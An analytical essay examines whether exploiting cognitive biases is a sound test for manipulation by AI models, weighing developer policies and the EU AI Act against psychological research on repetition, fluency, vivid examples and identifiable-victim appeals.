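# Exploiting cognitive biases as a criterion of manipulation

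## What does it mean to say that manipulation exploits cognitive biases?

Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, and people usually think it is wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and AI developers dispute its exact definition, but many of their proposals share the idea that manipulation works by exploiting cognitive biases, which are regular errors in human judgement. Used as a criterion, this idea classifies a message as manipulative if it works through the listener's mental shortcuts rather than through reasons and evidence. Some of the companies that build large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) use versions of this rule to judge what their models say.

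The main objection is that stories, vivid examples, framing, repetition and easy wording act on the same mental shortcuts as manipulation, even when they help someone understand a truth. If that is right, a rule against using those shortcuts would also rule out a good deal of teaching.

### Heuristics, biases and three ways to influence a person

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick judgement from little information. A traveller who picks the fuller of two unfamiliar restaurants relies on a heuristic, and it usually serves her well, because the other diners probably know something she doesn't. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from some standard of correct reasoning, and it often arises when someone uses a heuristic where it does not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) discusses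 an example from surgery. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. The two figures state the same fact, so these patients depart from the standard of consistency, which requires the same fact to lead to the same choice.

Explanations of how manipulation exploits biases usually rely on a theory of two kinds of thinking. Kong (2025) describes it in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, a plan for a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University. "System 1" is fast, automatic and associative, while "System 2" is slow, conscious and deliberate. A related theory in persuasion research, the heuristic-systematic model, adds a principle of least effort, which holds that people process messages using shortcuts by default and examine them closely only when their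 interests are engaged. Kong then assumes that manipulation depends on System 1 and rational persuasion on System 2, and concludes that persuasion aimed at System 1 is risky.

Kong acknowledges that that step is an assumption, and the principle of least effort gives some reason to doubt it. If people use mental shortcuts to process most messages, they process most true and useful messages that way too.

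The ordinary meaning of manipulation is easier to show than to define. The Stanford entry gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing while she plans to do another. He has tried reasoning with her without success, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, warn her that her friends will scorn her, play up something she fears, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. The entry lists ten such tactics and notes that not everyone will call all of them manipulation.

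Manipulation differs from both coercion and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes coercion as the forced restriction of a person's options. Rational persuasion, in its account, supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and lets the listener reflect, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Irving's tactics leave Tonya's options more or less open, but they do not rely on evidence surviving her scrutiny.

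The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if manipulation were defined as all influence between rational persuasion and coercion, anyone who also held that manipulation is always wrong would have to conclude that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Few people believe that. A definition therefore needs another way to distinguish manipulation from other influence in that middle ground, and the exploitation of biases is one candidate. Any rule that classifies a message as manipulative because it works through heuristics or biases can be called a bias-exploitation test.

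### Why the criterion is attractive

The criterion fits clear cases of manipulation. A shop that falsely announces "only two left" exploits the shortcut of assuming that scarce things are worth having. Peer pressure exploits the habit of following the crowd, which can also help a traveller find a good dinner. A surgeon who wants to operate may quote the survival rate because he knows that it tips patients towards consent. He has told no lie, so an account that looked only for false statements would miss this case, but the criterion covers it. It also offers a reason to object to what he did, which is that he relied on a quirk in the patient's judgement when he should have appealed to the judgement itself.

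The exploitation of a bias also seems to be visible in the text, so a judge can look for it without knowing the speaker's intentions or waiting to see the effect on the listener. This matters to a developer who has to assess a model before releasing it. Akbulut and colleagues look at process as well as outcome for nearly the same reason, which is that the model's behaviour is what an evaluator can reliably capture before release. In their method, a second language model reads the answers and marks any of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and pressure to conform.

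Kong's plan goes further in this direction. It calls for collecting roughly 1,000 comments labelled as rational persuasion and another 1,000 labelled as manipulation, to test whether language models can tell the two apart. The comments would come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Kong also suggests a prompt that has the model first consider whether readers will process a comment in System 1 or System 2, then use the answer to decide whether the comment is manipulative, without checking whether the comment is true.

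Many people think this last feature is the best thing about the criterion. Opponents in a dispute over taxes or immigration who disagree about the facts might still agree to rule out certain methods of persuasion, and a company with customers on both sides would rather police methods than conclusions. The feature is also useful to AI overseers, the people or systems whose judgements of an AI's output are used to train or approve it, because they will increasingly have to assess answers on subjects that the AI knows better than they do. An overseer who cannot check a diagnosis might still notice a trick in how the AI presents it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic expects the question of what counts as manipulative to become more pressing as AIs gain such advantages in knowledge.

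It is doubtful how independent of the facts the criterion is. DeepMind's eight cues include false promises and a false sense of urgency or scarcity, and a judge cannot tell from the wording alone whether a promise is false or a deadline is invented.

### Where developers and lawmakers use it

Google DeepMind's 2026 definition is the plainest example. Akbulut and colleagues write that manipulation influences a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason, and that a manipulator can do this by "exploiting cognitive heuristics or biases" or by misrepresenting information. This definition underlies the manipulation results that DeepMind published for its Gemini 3 Pro model. Under it, exploiting biases is only one way to manipulate, and the manipulator has to act deliberately. But the definition covers heuristics as well as biases, and a heuristic often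 gives the right answer, so read literally it includes cases where the listener ends up believing something true for a reasonably good reason.

Anthropic's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) appeared on 21 January 2026. Its current text tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and never by "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It describes manipulation as the use of illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It also gives a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on biases, which is that it is a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out.

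The passage allows Claude to appeal to emotion where the appeal is "accurate and relevant", but the clause on biases has no such condition. Yet a patient's story in a medical explanation could fall under either clause, since it stirs feeling and also works through mental shortcuts. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic approves of framing. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid deception while choosing what to emphasise and how to frame it compassionately. Anthropic evidently does not mean to ban every technique that relies on a known bias. It acknowledges that the line between manipulative and respectful influence can get "ethically complicated", and it leaves Claude to judge where to draw that line.

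OpenAI instead starts from what it wants to protect. On 29 October 2026 it published a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* summarises this value as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports new principles meant to strengthen people's capacity to understand, choose and act.

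A standard like this specifies what manipulation damages but not how. It would favour a story that helps a patient understand her result over one that confuses her, but it gives less guidance when the two are hard to tell apart. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

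European law asks for much more than a suspect technique. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which Kong quotes in full, prohibits an AI system only where several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
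- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes "significant harm" to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Kong presents the Act's prohibition as a reason to separate rational persuasion from manipulation that "exploits cognitive biases". That phrase is Kong's, and the paragraph of the Act containing the prohibition does not mention biases. Kong also notes that people disagree about what the paragraph's terms for the techniques mean.

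The Act's extra conditions exclude many cases. An AI tutor that uses a vivid story to explain a point about probability impairs nobody's informed decision and harms no one, so the Act does not prohibit it, however strongly the story works on heuristics. DeepMind's researchers chose not to require significant harm because they could not ethically inflict real harm on the people in their experiments, wanted to detect lesser harms as well, and thought that small harms to individuals might add up to a large one for society. These are good reasons, but without that requirement, such an evaluation depends more than the Act does on how it defines a manipulative technique.

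### What a criterion has to get right

A criterion for manipulation can produce false alarms, where it flags good communication as manipulation, and misses, where it fails to flag manipulation. A usable criterion keeps both rare. Avoiding only one kind of error is easy, because a criterion could avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing.

Philosophers have encountered this difficulty with the related idea that manipulation bypasses reason. If bypassing reason means what hypnosis or subliminal advertising supposedly does, none of Irving's ten tactics qualifies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, and the definition misses many cases of manipulation. If it means any influence that is not strictly rational, the definition counts graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview as manipulation.

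For a test that looks at techniques, the requirement comes down to a comparison of frequencies. Let *T* be some technique, such as telling a patient's story. Seeing *T* in a message is evidence of manipulation only if

P(*T* | manipulative message) > P(*T* | good message),

that is, only if manipulators use the technique more often than good explainers do. If both use it equally often, its presence carries no information, whatever the psychology behind it. The claim that stories act on heuristics does not settle the matter, because it is a claim about how stories work and not about who tells them.

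Even a technique that carries information may be a poor test for manipulation when manipulation is uncommon. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are manipulative, and a test catches 18 of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the 980 honest answers. It then flags 116 answers, 98 of them honest, so anyone who acts on the flags will mostly be correcting honest answers.

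In AI training the flags would have consequences of their own. A developer typically trains a language model in part by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty is an amount subtracted from that score, or reward, when an answer is flagged. In symbols,

*R* = *H* − *λF*,

where *H* is the score that an answer earns for its helpfulness, *F* is 1 if the test flags the answer and 0 if it does not, *λ* is the size of the penalty, and *R* is the reward that drives the training. Say that an honest explanation scores 7 without a story and 8 with one, because people follow it better. If the test flags stories and the penalty is 3, the version with the story earns 5 and the plain version still earns 7. Training will push the model towards the plain version, although it is the worse explanation. Meanwhile a manipulative answer that avoids every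 flagged technique keeps its whole score. The errors of the test thus become habits of the model.

A written rule can easily be turned into an automatic score. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit of 16 models from six developers in which a judge model scored answers against each statement in a developer's published rules. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important statements, including one on avoiding political manipulation. The audit measured finished models, but a developer could use similar scores in training. A written rule need not become a mechanical penalty, however. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training Claude, but also warns that specific rules, though they make behaviour easier to predict and test, can go wrong when a model follows them too rigidly. That risk is greatest where a developer turns the clause about biases into a checklist.

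### Two messages about a screening test

An invented example puts the difficulty in a small space. Someone asks an AI model what it means to test positive in screening for a rare disease. The model might give this accurate message:

> Ruth felt fine, but her test came back positive. A second test found the disease, and her doctors treated it early. Ruth was the exception, since nine in ten people who test positive do not have the disease. A second test will show whether you do.

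Or it might give this misleading one:

> Ruth felt fine, but her test came back positive. A second test confirmed the disease, and her doctors treated it early. Nine in ten people who have the disease test positive. A second test will show whether you have it.

Every sentence in both messages can be true of the same test. When a disease is rare, a test can detect nine in ten of the people who have it and still give mostly false positives, because so many more people do not have it. The accurate message leaves the reader correctly believing that she is probably healthy and should have the second test. The misleading message encourages her to mistake the test's detection rate for her own chance of being ill, and so to conclude that this chance is nine in ten. If whoever set up the model also sells treatment for the disease and is counting on that mistake, the misleading message is a very clear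 case of manipulation.

The two messages share Ruth's story, the short sentences, the familiar words and even the number. A test based only on the story or the easy wording will therefore either wrongly flag the accurate message or miss the misleading one.

A defender of the criterion could fairly reply that the misleading message exploits one bias that the accurate message does not, the tendency to confuse the share of sick people who test positive with the share of positive people who are sick. A finer test could look for that confusion and ignore the story. But to apply the finer test, a judge has to know which share answers the patient's question and notice that the message gave the other one. The judge is then checking whether the message leads to the right belief about the disease, so the criterion no longer works without knowing who is right. An overseer can look up the figures for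 a screening test, but may not be able to do the same on a subject that the AI understands better.

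## Do repetition and easy wording mislead people or help them learn?

The two messages about Ruth used the same short sentences and everyday words. Such wording adds to a message's fluency, or how easily people take it in. Fluency also depends on the contrast between print and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*). Repetition increases fluency too, since people process a sentence more easily when they have met it before.

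Psychologists have found that people tend to believe what they take in easily, which is why repetition and easy wording are suspected of misleading them. Teachers also use both to help students understand and remember.

### How ease becomes a sign of truth

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes how repetition can make a statement seem true. A person processes a statement more easily the second time she encounters it, even if she has forgotten the first. She notices the ease but not its source. If she has to decide whether the statement is true and has nothing better to go on, she takes the ease as a sign that it is. Repetition can also work through memory, when she recalls having heard the statement and reasons that it is probably right.

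Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) started this research with an experiment reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. People came to three sessions, two weeks apart. Each time they read 60 plausible statements, which few college students could have confirmed or ruled out from memory, and marked on a scale how sure they were about the truth of each. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes a true one, that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and a false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Some statements were repeated in later sessions. People grew more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the others did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

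In a later experiment by Begg and colleagues, which Reber and Unkelbach recount, participants heard statements in a man's or a woman's voice and learned that everything one speaker said was false. They still judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt easy to process.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, pools 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates the effect at *g* = 0.37, where *g* is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The estimate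 includes a correction for small studies with null results, which seem to be missing from the literature. Most of the studies raised some concern about bias, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but those studies did not find significantly larger effects than the rest.

The review's separate estimates for true and false statements are its most useful numbers for the dispute about manipulation. The effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the gap was not significant once Ye and colleagues allowed for other differences between the studies. Repetition therefore seems to increase belief in true statements about as much as in false ones. Belief also keeps rising with more repetitions, at least for trivia. Hassan and Barber (2021) found this in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, where they showed people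 statements up to 27 times.

The evidence on easy reading is weaker. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half of the 32 statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones somewhat more often. The effect was small, about a quarter of the usual effect of repetition.

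The effect of visual contrast on whether people judge a statement true may be smaller than earlier studies suggested, or absent. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies based on an earlier finding that people are most swayed when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so higher contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements truer, whether or not the change in contrast was unexpected. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

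Text colour is a poor stand-in for wording because changing it doesn't change the words. Rhyme is a closer comparison. Reber and Unkelbach cite an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than the same proverb ending in "conjointly". But a rhyming proverb is very different from a plain explanation of a medical test, so a critic of plain explanations would need better evidence than experiments with rhymes and coloured letters.

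### Does knowing the answer protect people?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that people probably knew to be true or false. The study used general norms and a multiple-choice quiz to check what participants knew. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only affected belief in claims that people could not check from memory. On that assumption, nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean by reading it twice.

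Fazio and colleagues then compared two explanations, which Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, write out as formulas. Let *K* be the probability that a person retrieves the right answer from memory, *F* the probability that she relies on ease and therefore says "true", and *G* the probability that she says "true" when she is only guessing. If she searches her memory first, and turns to ease only when that fails, the chance that she calls a false statement true is

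(1 − *K*)*F* + (1 − *K*)(1 − *F*)*G*.

If ease comes first and she consults her memory only when she does not rely on it, the chance is

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*.

It matters a good deal whether memory or ease comes first. Suppose a person knows her subject fairly well (*K* = 0.8) and guesses evenly (*G* = 0.5), and repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2. Under both explanations, she accepts 10% of new falsehoods. If memory comes first, she accepts 12% of repeated ones, an increase hardly worth worrying about. If ease comes first, she accepts 28%. For true statements, both explanations predict that repetition raises her acceptance rate from 90% to 92%. The dispute is therefore about how often people accept repeated falsehoods when they know better.

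Fazio and colleagues found that their data better fitted the explanation in which people rely on ease before memory. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this. In its first experiment, 198 people rated how interesting some statements were, then judged the truth of those statements and new ones. Repetition had its largest effect on true statements (0.37 on a scale like that of *g*), a smaller one on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and the smallest on absurd ones (0.17). The explanation in which people rely on memory first fitted these data better. In a second experiment, with 126 students, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.50 and had no clear effect on belief in false ones.

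Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments, which suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. But they could not rule out that repetition only changes how people guess when they don't know, provided that recognising a truth and recognising a falsehood draw on different amounts of knowledge. The question is open, but "knowledge does not protect" looks too strong as a summary. Knowledge seems to protect people partially, and more so against absurd claims. It can still fail to protect them on subjects where they hold firm views. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people who accepted climate science gave more credit to sceptical claims after seeing them repeated.

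How much repetition increases belief in a claim depends heavily on what people do when they first read it. In the review by Ye and colleagues, the pooled effect was 0.47 when people only read the statements and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. It fell to 0.10 when they had to judge whether each statement was true. This protection may fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference. Specific signs that a given statement was false worked better. On average, they made people believe the repeated statement less than a new one, though a label alone did little in the few experiments that used one.

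An AI system could use this by stating its main point three times and asking the reader, at the first mention, whether the point fits what she already knows. A bias-exploitation test that counts repetitions would flag that answer as readily as one that kept repeating a slogan.

### Repetition and context as aids to learning

Memory researchers study repetition as a way to help people learn. Students who spread their study of the same material over several sessions usually remember more on a later test than students who do it all at once. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, collected 839 measurements of this effect from 317 experiments. They found that the best gap between sessions is longer when the final test is further away, so a student with an exam next week should review sooner than one who wants to remember the material next year.

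In the two studies reported in *Optimizing Distributed Practice*, the best gap between study sessions improved final recall by up to 150%. As the gap lengthened, scores rose steeply and then gradually declined. The paper recommends cumulative reviews, in which a course keeps returning to earlier material.

Hasher and colleagues showed people the same statements at two-week intervals, much the same schedule a teacher might have chosen to help a class remember them. Studies like theirs measure whether people believe a statement, while studies of learning measure whether they can recall it, but an explanation of something true usually aims at both. For example, remembering that most positive test results are false alarms doesn't help a patient who doesn't believe it.

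The memory experiments don't show that repetition favours the truth, since people who studied false statements at well-chosen intervals would presumably remember them very well too. But the experiments do show a drawback of a rule against repetition. If an AI tutor avoided returning to a point because repetition makes claims feel true, it would give up one of the better-supported learning methods.

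Corrections raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Restating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar. A writer can reduce this risk by repeating the correct fact instead, and by saying plainly that the myth is false wherever she has to mention it. Repeating the fact uses the illusory truth effect on purpose, but that seems hard to object to when the fact is true and the myth has already been repeated for years.

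Context that helps a reader understand a statement also makes it easier to process. The statement that nine in ten people who test positive are healthy is baffling on its own, but easier to take in if the writer adds that the disease is rare. The reader will probably also find it more believable, and she should, because she now has a reason for it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* makes the general point that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve a higher rating for truth, whereas a repeated claim may be easier to process for no good reason. People are poor at telling these two kinds of ease apart.

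A judge who sees only that a message is easy to read cannot tell either, and has to follow the argument to find out.

### When familiarity is a good guide

If ease were unrelated to truth outside the laboratory, relying on it would always be a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach argue that it usually is related. Their argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how probable something is in the light of evidence. Write *true* for a true statement and *fluent* for one that a person processes easily. Then

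P(*true* | *fluent*) = P(*fluent* | *true*)P(*true*) / [P(*fluent* | *true*)P(*true*) + P(*fluent* | *false*)P(*false*)].

They consider only statements that a person has heard before, and assume that hearing a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The formula then simplifies to P(*true* | *fluent*) = P(*true*), the share of those statements that are true. If that share is more than half, trusting familiar statements is more accurate than tossing a coin.

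In one experiment, people called about 60% of repeated statements true. Suppose people accept familiar statements at that rate, whether the statements are true or false. If 90 of 100 familiar statements are true, people would accept 54 of the 90 true ones and reject 4 of the 10 false ones, so they would be right 58 times in 100. If 90 of the 100 were false, they would be right only 42 times.

On these assumptions, ease does not help people pick out the truths among the claims they have already heard, because the falsehoods feel just as easy. The benefit comes entirely from living among people who mostly tell the truth. Ease can separate true claims from false ones only if each truth is also repeated more often than each falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach think this is generally the case. A pyramid, for example, has only one correct height, so people who get it right all repeat the same figure,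 while people who get it wrong give different ones. Speakers also mostly say what they believe, and a study of cancer information on Wikipedia and on a professional database found errors in fewer than 2% of cases. But Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how many of the statements people meet are true.

Whether familiarity is a good guide to truth depends on who repeats the claims. Suppose there are 1,000 claims about health, half of them true, and a reader has already met 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones through ordinary sources. Of the claims familiar to her, 75% are true. If an advertising campaign then makes another 300 false claims familiar to her, that share falls to 30%.

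| Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, before the campaign | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Unfamiliar, before the campaign | 350 | 450 | 44% |
| Familiar, after the campaign | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Unfamiliar, after the campaign | 350 | 150 | 70% |

She does well to trust what sounds familiar before the campaign but would do better to distrust it afterwards, even though the way she thinks hasn't changed. The campaign made this habit less reliable by repeating false claims. If a health service had repeated 300 true claims instead, the habit would have become more reliable.

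People can adjust to an environment where ease is misleading if they get clear feedback. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Unkelbach in which the easy-to-read statements in a training phase were all false and the hard-to-read ones all true. Afterwards, participants tended to judge hard-to-read statements true. They also applied the lesson to repetition, becoming more suspicious of statements they had seen before. This suggests that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because it has served them well, and that they can unlearn it.

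But everyday life rarely offers such clear feedback. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* found the effect both in settings with a lot of advertising and in settings with little, so people did not learn to discount familiar claims from heavy advertising alone. The effect disappeared when people focused on accuracy.

The pyramid argument also has an exception that matters for hard truths, meaning true claims that their audience finds counterintuitive or unwelcome. Mistakes are scattered only if no particular one has become common. When one has, people have heard it many times and the correct account seldom or never, so the false statement is the familiar one. A patient who assumes that a positive test result means she is ill may be in this position. If her doctor repeats the correct account until it sounds familiar too, he removes the mistake's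 undeserved advantage.

### Does smooth teaching create a false sense of understanding?

A student may follow an explanation so easily that she thinks she has mastered it and stops studying too soon, even if every sentence in it is true. This is a more serious objection to easy wording than the worry about coloured letters, because it applies to honest teachers.

Psychologists study this question by asking people to predict how well they will remember something. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* reports that researchers still dispute whether easy-to-read material inflates those predictions. It describes an experiment in which Susser and colleagues showed people words, each preceded by a matching or non-matching prompt. Matching prompts always helped people name the words faster, but they raised people's predictions only when the prompts were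 easy to notice. Susser and colleagues concluded that people were applying a belief about what makes words memorable, and that the feeling of ease did not directly affect their predictions. The paper adds that the prompts that were hard to notice may have made too little difference to ease. Because these experiments used single words, they are at best indirect evidence about a lecture or a chatbot's explanation.

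Even if smooth teaching makes students overconfident, it does not follow that teachers should be less clear. A less clear explanation might reduce both how much students learn and how much they think they have learned. An argument against smooth teaching would need evidence that people learn or reason better when the material is harder to take in.

There is a little evidence that making text harder to read can help people. They sometimes recognise words better later if the words were hard to make out, perhaps because they put in more effort. Alter and colleagues also reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the problems were in a hard-to-read font. If that result held up, an overseer might have reason to prefer a less polished answer. But *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers have had difficulty replicating it, citing Thompson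 and colleagues in particular.

A teacher who suspects that her students are overconfident can address it more directly by giving them a problem to solve. An AI tutor can do the same after a clear explanation by asking the patient what her own positive result means. If she answers that she has a nine in ten chance of being ill, they both learn that she has misunderstood.

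## Do vivid examples and stories distort judgement or aid understanding?

An event that comes to mind easily seems common, much as a sentence that reads smoothly seems true. Vivid examples and stories are easy to remember, so they can make a rare event seem common. But they also help students grasp and remember a general point, which is why teachers use them.

### How memorable examples distort estimates

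*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) named the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, a woman might estimate the divorce rate in her town by thinking of divorces among the people she knows. The habit often works because people generally recall common things more easily than rare ones, and Tversky and Kahneman called ease of recall an "ecologically valid" clue to frequency. It fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example easy to recall.

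People are good at sensing this ease. Tversky and Kahneman gave them seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes, or how many flowers or Russian novelists they could name. The average estimates closely followed the numbers people actually produced, with correlations of 0.96 for the words and 0.93 for the categories, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. People make errors when they use this sense of their own memories to judge how often things happen in the world.

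In one test, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. In another version of the study, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

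Another study comes closer to the worry about manipulation, because the researchers chose what people would remember. They played recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. A separate group recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the other 20. Someone who judged by the names they could recall would put the famous group at 59% of the list, when it was 49%.

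*Availability*, an essay on the availability heuristic from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease caused about sixteen times as many deaths as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. One likely reason for the error is that people talk more about murders. Nobody had to lie to produce it, and a newspaper can produce a similar error by choosing which true stories to print.

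A plausible connection can even lead people to misjudge evidence they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Chapman and Chapman, who showed untrained judges the diagnoses and test results of imaginary patients, including drawings of a person. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, apparently because suspicion makes people think of eyes. Such errors persisted even when the symptom and the diagnosis went together less often than chance would predict.

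But an example that is easy to imagine can also correct a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size one could form from a group of ten. Estimates fell as the size of the committee rose from two members to eight, because small committees are easier to picture. In fact there are as many committees of eight as of two:

C(10, 2) = C(10, 8) = 45,

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* people from *n*. Readers who get little from the formula can imagine ten people in a room and send two of them out. The two outside make one committee and the eight inside make another, so every committee of two comes with exactly one committee of eight. This explanation works because it is easy to picture, which is also what made the small committees seem more numerous.

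### One child or millions?

A charity can ask for money by describing one hungry child or by citing figures about millions. Psychologists call the tendency to give more to a specific person the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested it at a university in Pennsylvania in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children.

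One version of the letter had a picture of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other listed facts about hunger, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics about them. The average donations were as follows.

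| Letter | Without the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Figures | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Rokia's letter raised more than twice as much as the figures, but only among people who had not read the lesson. The lesson reduced gifts to Rokia without noticeably increasing gifts to the millions. In a later experiment with 159 people, Rokia's letter raised $2.38 on average, the figures raised $1.14, and a letter with both raised $1.43. In another experiment, people who had just worked through arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had described their feelings, but the two groups gave about the same in response to the figures.

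The bias that Small and colleagues identify is inconsistency. There is no correct amount to give to a hungry child, so we cannot tell from the donations whether people gave too much to Rokia or too little to the others. The donations therefore do not establish that the story about Rokia exploited a bias and the figures did not. The lesson made people more consistent, but by leading them to give less. Small and colleagues suggest that appeals with a poster child may be a "second best" arrangement, because people might give less in total without them.

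Donors may also have had a reason to give more to Rokia. Five dollars can seem pointless against the hunger of millions, while Rokia's letter promised that a gift would change her life. It also said that any money would go to her, although Small and colleagues report that the donations went to Save the Children. If the charity spent the money on its general work, a donor could fairly complain about the promise, but that complaint would have nothing to do with Rokia's picture.

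The evidence that sympathy caused the difference is fairly weak. People's ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the two letters. Those ratings correlated more strongly with donations among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), but Small and colleagues call this only suggestive.

The effect may not be real. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one replication of the study, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classes it as failed. In the first of the original experiments, the choice of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations that the lesson did not explain. In the replication, the corresponding figure was 0.0%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.3%. The original experiment had about 30 people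 in each group, few enough for chance to produce a large difference. Other recent attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. A bias-exploitation test that flagged stories about single victims would therefore penalise them for an influence they may not have.

### Do absorbed readers stop arguing back?

A reader absorbed in a story may not stop to ask whether it is right. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation", a state in which attention, mental images and feelings focus on the story's events. They measured it with 15 questions, including whether the reader's mind had wandered and whether she could easily picture the events.

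Most of the experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a story adapted from a true account, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. In experiments with 97, 274 and 258 people, the last of which used a different story, readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to those it implied. In another, with 69 people, highly absorbed readers also found fewer "false notes" in the story. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to readers' absorption or beliefs.

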